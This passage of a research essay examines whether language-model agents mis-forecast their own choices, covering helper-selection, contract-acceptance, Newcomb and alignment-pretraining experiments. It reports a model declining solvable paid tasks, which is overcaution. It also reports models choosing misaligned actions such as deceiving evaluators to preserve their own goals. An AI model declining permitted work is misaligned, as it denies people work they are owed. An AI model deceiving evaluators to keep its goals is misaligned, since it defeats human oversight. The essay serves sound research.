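An agent can get stuck like this without any beliefs about itself. Suppose it tries each helper once and then always uses the one with the better average. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, A gets its first question wrong and B gets its first question right. A's average is then 0, and B's can never fall to 0, so the agent uses B forever. Choi and colleagues prove a similar result, in which an agent that always picks the option with the best average so far keeps losing at a steady rate.

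The experimenters didn't ask the models which helper they expected to choose, so the experiment can't rule out that a self-forecast made things worse. But too few trials would be enough to explain what happened.

It is unclear whether better prompts would fix this. In their later experiments, Choi and colleagues told models to balance exploring with using what they knew, and the models often did worse than picking helpers at random. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) is more optimistic about prompting, but finds that the models it tested had trouble with small differences between options.

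### Forecasting success and declining work

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered each model nine contracts in a row, in 512 different sequences. Each contract was a Python task that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and they chose the tasks so that the model could solve about half of them. Before accepting or declining each contract, the model predicted its own probability of success. It learned whether it would have solved the task only after accepting the contract.

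The models' decisions were roughly consistent with maximising expected utility given the probabilities of success they stated. But those probabilities were too high, which is the opposite of the five-and-ten agent's mistake. Overconfidence should be easier to correct, because an agent that accepts too much work finds out when it fails. Even so, GPT-4.1's forecasts hardly changed over the nine contracts, and every model was still overconfident at the end.

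Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose, but it didn't get better at telling which tasks it could do. If a model can solve half the tasks and accepts half, then for every task it accepts and fails, there is another it declines and could have solved. So Sonnet 3.5 almost certainly turned down paying work it could do, and it got no feedback on that work.

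The likely cause is that the model couldn't tell hard tasks from easy ones. Barkan and colleagues asked the model how likely it was to succeed if it tried, and nothing in their results suggests that expecting to decline a contract lowered this forecast. A model that underrated itself would be more worrying, because it would decline the contracts that could show it was wrong. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim report on similar decisions, finds that individual models can lean towards overconfidence or underconfidence in how they act.

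### Learning how AIs behave

A model can also learn a forecast of its own behaviour from what people write about AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, changing only the training text about AI. They gave each version scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving evaluators to preserve its own goals. They wrote extra training documents about some of the scenarios and kept the others for comparison.

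| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As found on the web | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The extra documents made up only about 1% of the training text. Documents about well-behaved AIs had a large effect that carried over to new scenarios, while documents about misaligned AIs had a small effect that did not carry over.

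This looks like a self-fulfilling belief. The model learned how AI assistants act, and acted that way when a prompt told it that it was one. It behaved like the conformist in the earlier table of responses to a forecast, which takes whichever bill it hears it will take. But Tice and colleagues didn't measure what the models expected the other action to lead to, so the results don't show that a self-forecast lowered the models' estimate of that action. The documents also explained why the AI had avoided the alternative, so the models may have learned arguments against it. Those arguments would have changed their choices even if the documents had been about people.

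### When a model sees its own answer

One experiment did measure estimates. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was correct for a city. Then they asked again, either showing the model its first answer or replacing it with "xx". In some conditions they also gave it made-up advice that they attributed to a second model.

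Without advice, the model's confidence matched its accuracy almost exactly when its first answer was hidden, but when it could see that answer, it was overconfident by about 21 percentage points and never changed its answer. Across all conditions, it switched answers 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. The model wasn't simply copying what it saw, because in a much easier task, Kumaran and colleagues sometimes displayed a wrong answer as if the model had given it, and the model corrected it about three quarters of the time.

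The first answer gave the model no new information about the city, so knowledge of its own choice distorted its estimate. This is the clearest sign that the second condition can hold for a language model. But the model was looking at a past answer, and a forecast of a future choice might affect it differently. The two latitudes were also rival answers to one question, so more confidence in one meant less in the other. An agent choosing between two tools can become surer that it will use one without having any reason to think worse of the other, since both can be good.

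### Newcomb-like problems

EDT usually recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, which means leaving the smaller sum behind. Models' answers to such problems are therefore some evidence of whether they use EDT's kind of reasoning, which makes spurious estimates possible.

Models seem able to take account of how well another agent's choices match their own. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Cuhel, Za and Panos analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. When the other player's choices matched their own, models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy of themselves, so cooperation depended on the expected match between the choices.

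Caspar Oesterheld and others introduced a test of decision-theory questions in 2024. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, a LessWrong post, reports their finding that models which did better on these questions, and more capable models generally, were more likely to one-box. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scores 98% on the 407 questions that have objectively correct answers. Random guessing would score 40%, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes the results.

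Reasoning correctly about a puzzle doesn't guarantee that the reasoning decides the answer. The author of *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* put Newcomb's problem to seven models in early 2026, with only a few prompts each. All seven one-boxed. The author then cut the large prize from $1,000,000 to $1,001, with $1,000 still in the small box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected winnings are

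one box: 0.99 × 1,001 ≈ $991,

both boxes: 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001 ≈ $1,010,

so EDT now recommends taking both. DeepSeek V3.2 worked this out and switched. Grok 4 arrived at about the same two figures and still took one box, so its answer didn't come from comparing them.

None of these answers is a five-and-ten error. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice is evidence about the money, and EDT's estimates are accurate. The post's smoking-lesion question is closer to the malfunction example, since smoking looks bad only because it shares a cause with cancer. Nearly all the models said with high confidence that they would smoke, so at least on a famous puzzle, they don't treat an action as harmful just because it is a bad sign.

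Training can change these attitudes. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes training the model Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself, using reinforcement learning, which makes a model's better-scoring responses more likely. Each response was scored by its average payoff against the other responses in its group. If a fraction c of a large group cooperates, a cooperator scores about 2c − 1 and a defector about 2c. Training therefore favours defection, even though the group's average payoff is c, which falls from 1 when everyone cooperates to 0 when everyone defects.

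After this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say that causal decision theory is correct. On 130 questions about its attitudes, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. The false-estimate explanation doesn't apply, because training sampled both actions many times. The feedback accurately measured what one response gains by departing from the rest, but that is the wrong thing to measure when the choices depend on one another, as in Garrabrant's variant of the five-and-ten problem with a predictor.

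### A test that would decide the matter

An experimenter could test the second condition on its own by giving an agent two tools with fixed success rates, 0.6 for the first and 0.9 for the second. In one group of runs, the experimenter tells the agent it has a 50% chance of picking the first tool, and in another, a 99% chance. Everything else is the same, including the record of past results that the agent sees. Before each choice, the experimenter asks the agent to estimate each tool's success rate.

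| Effect of the 99% forecast on the estimate for the second tool | Agent's choice | Interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falls below the estimate for the first | First tool | A five-and-ten error |
| None | First tool | Conformity, without a wrong estimate |
| Falls, but stays above the estimate for the first | Second tool | The forecast distorts the estimate, too little to matter |
| None | Second tool | No effect |

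A lower estimate wouldn't prove a mistake if the agent thought the forecaster knew something about the tools. Suppose the agent thinks that the second tool's success rate is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3, so its estimate is 0.6. It also believes that an informed forecaster would predict the first tool 90% of the time if the second is bad and 10% of the time if it is good. After hearing that forecast, it should give the second tool only a 10% chance of being good, and its estimate should fall to

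0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36.

This is sound reasoning, so the forecast has to come from something unrelated to quality, such as a habit of picking the first tool in a list, and the agent has to know where it comes from. A third group could hear the same forecast about a different agent. If their estimates fell just as much, the cause would be the suggestion in the prompt rather than self-prediction.

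The experimenter should also vary how much evidence the agent has about the second tool. If the agent has seen that tool succeed nine times out of ten, a forecast should hardly move its estimate, but the forecast could distort the estimate more if the agent has seen one result or none. Each run could then continue for 50 rounds with feedback only on the chosen tool, and a program could force a few uses of the second tool in half of the runs. If the agent is making a five-and-ten error, its low estimate should persist in the runs without forced uses and recover in the others.

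Some agents would get stuck on the first tool even without a self-prediction error. An agent that tries each tool once and then follows the better average has a 0.6 × 0.1 = 6% chance of seeing the first succeed and the second fail, after which it never uses the second again. So the experimenter should compare how often agents get stuck at 99% and at 50%, instead of counting every stuck agent as a self-prediction error.

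Nobody appears to have published this experiment as of October 2026. Kumaran and colleagues come closest, because they changed only whether a model could see its own choice and then measured its confidence. Choi and colleagues used most of the remaining set-up, with two options, fixed success rates and feedback only on the chosen option.

### Can training feedback remove these errors?

Some people expect training to remove the problem. Developers run a model through huge numbers of tasks and reward success, so the model doesn't have to discover in one session that the profiler works. Even the small Kimi experiment used about 36,000 responses (70 steps of 512). If the model had chosen some neglected action with a constant probability of 0.002 per response, it would have tried that action about 70 times. If the action earned more reward, training would have made it more common.

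A model also starts with a great deal of evidence from people's choices, so on this view it avoids the five-and-ten problem for the same reason as the human who has spent money before.

Tice and colleagues offer some support for this. After identical post-training, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AIs chose misaligned actions less often than the model trained on ordinary web text. Post-training had reversed the effect of those documents.

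The other side expects errors to persist wherever feedback is missing. Demski and Garrabrant call the five-and-ten error stable, meaning that an agent can't get rid of it by learning or thinking more. They were writing about logic-based agents, but the point about learning applies to any agent that gets feedback only on the actions it takes. Cooper and colleagues observe that models are typically worse at tasks whose results nobody can check by experiment or proof. Training is also unlikely to cover a company's new internal tool, or an action that developers consider too dangerous to sample. Post-training in Tice and colleagues' experiment didn't remove all the effects of earlier training either. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the version that had read about well-behaved AIs chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the version trained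 on ordinary web text.

This side's argument is strong on untested options, and the experiment with two helpers shows that capable models can neglect an option they could easily test. The argument is weaker on self-prediction, because a model without feedback on an action can still estimate its value from descriptions, without consulting a forecast of its own choice. Models may or may not keep doing so as they learn more about themselves. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* argues that intelligent agents may generally come to model themselves, because they must deal with other agents that model them. An agent that keeps a record of its choices and reads it before each decision would already have such a forecast available.
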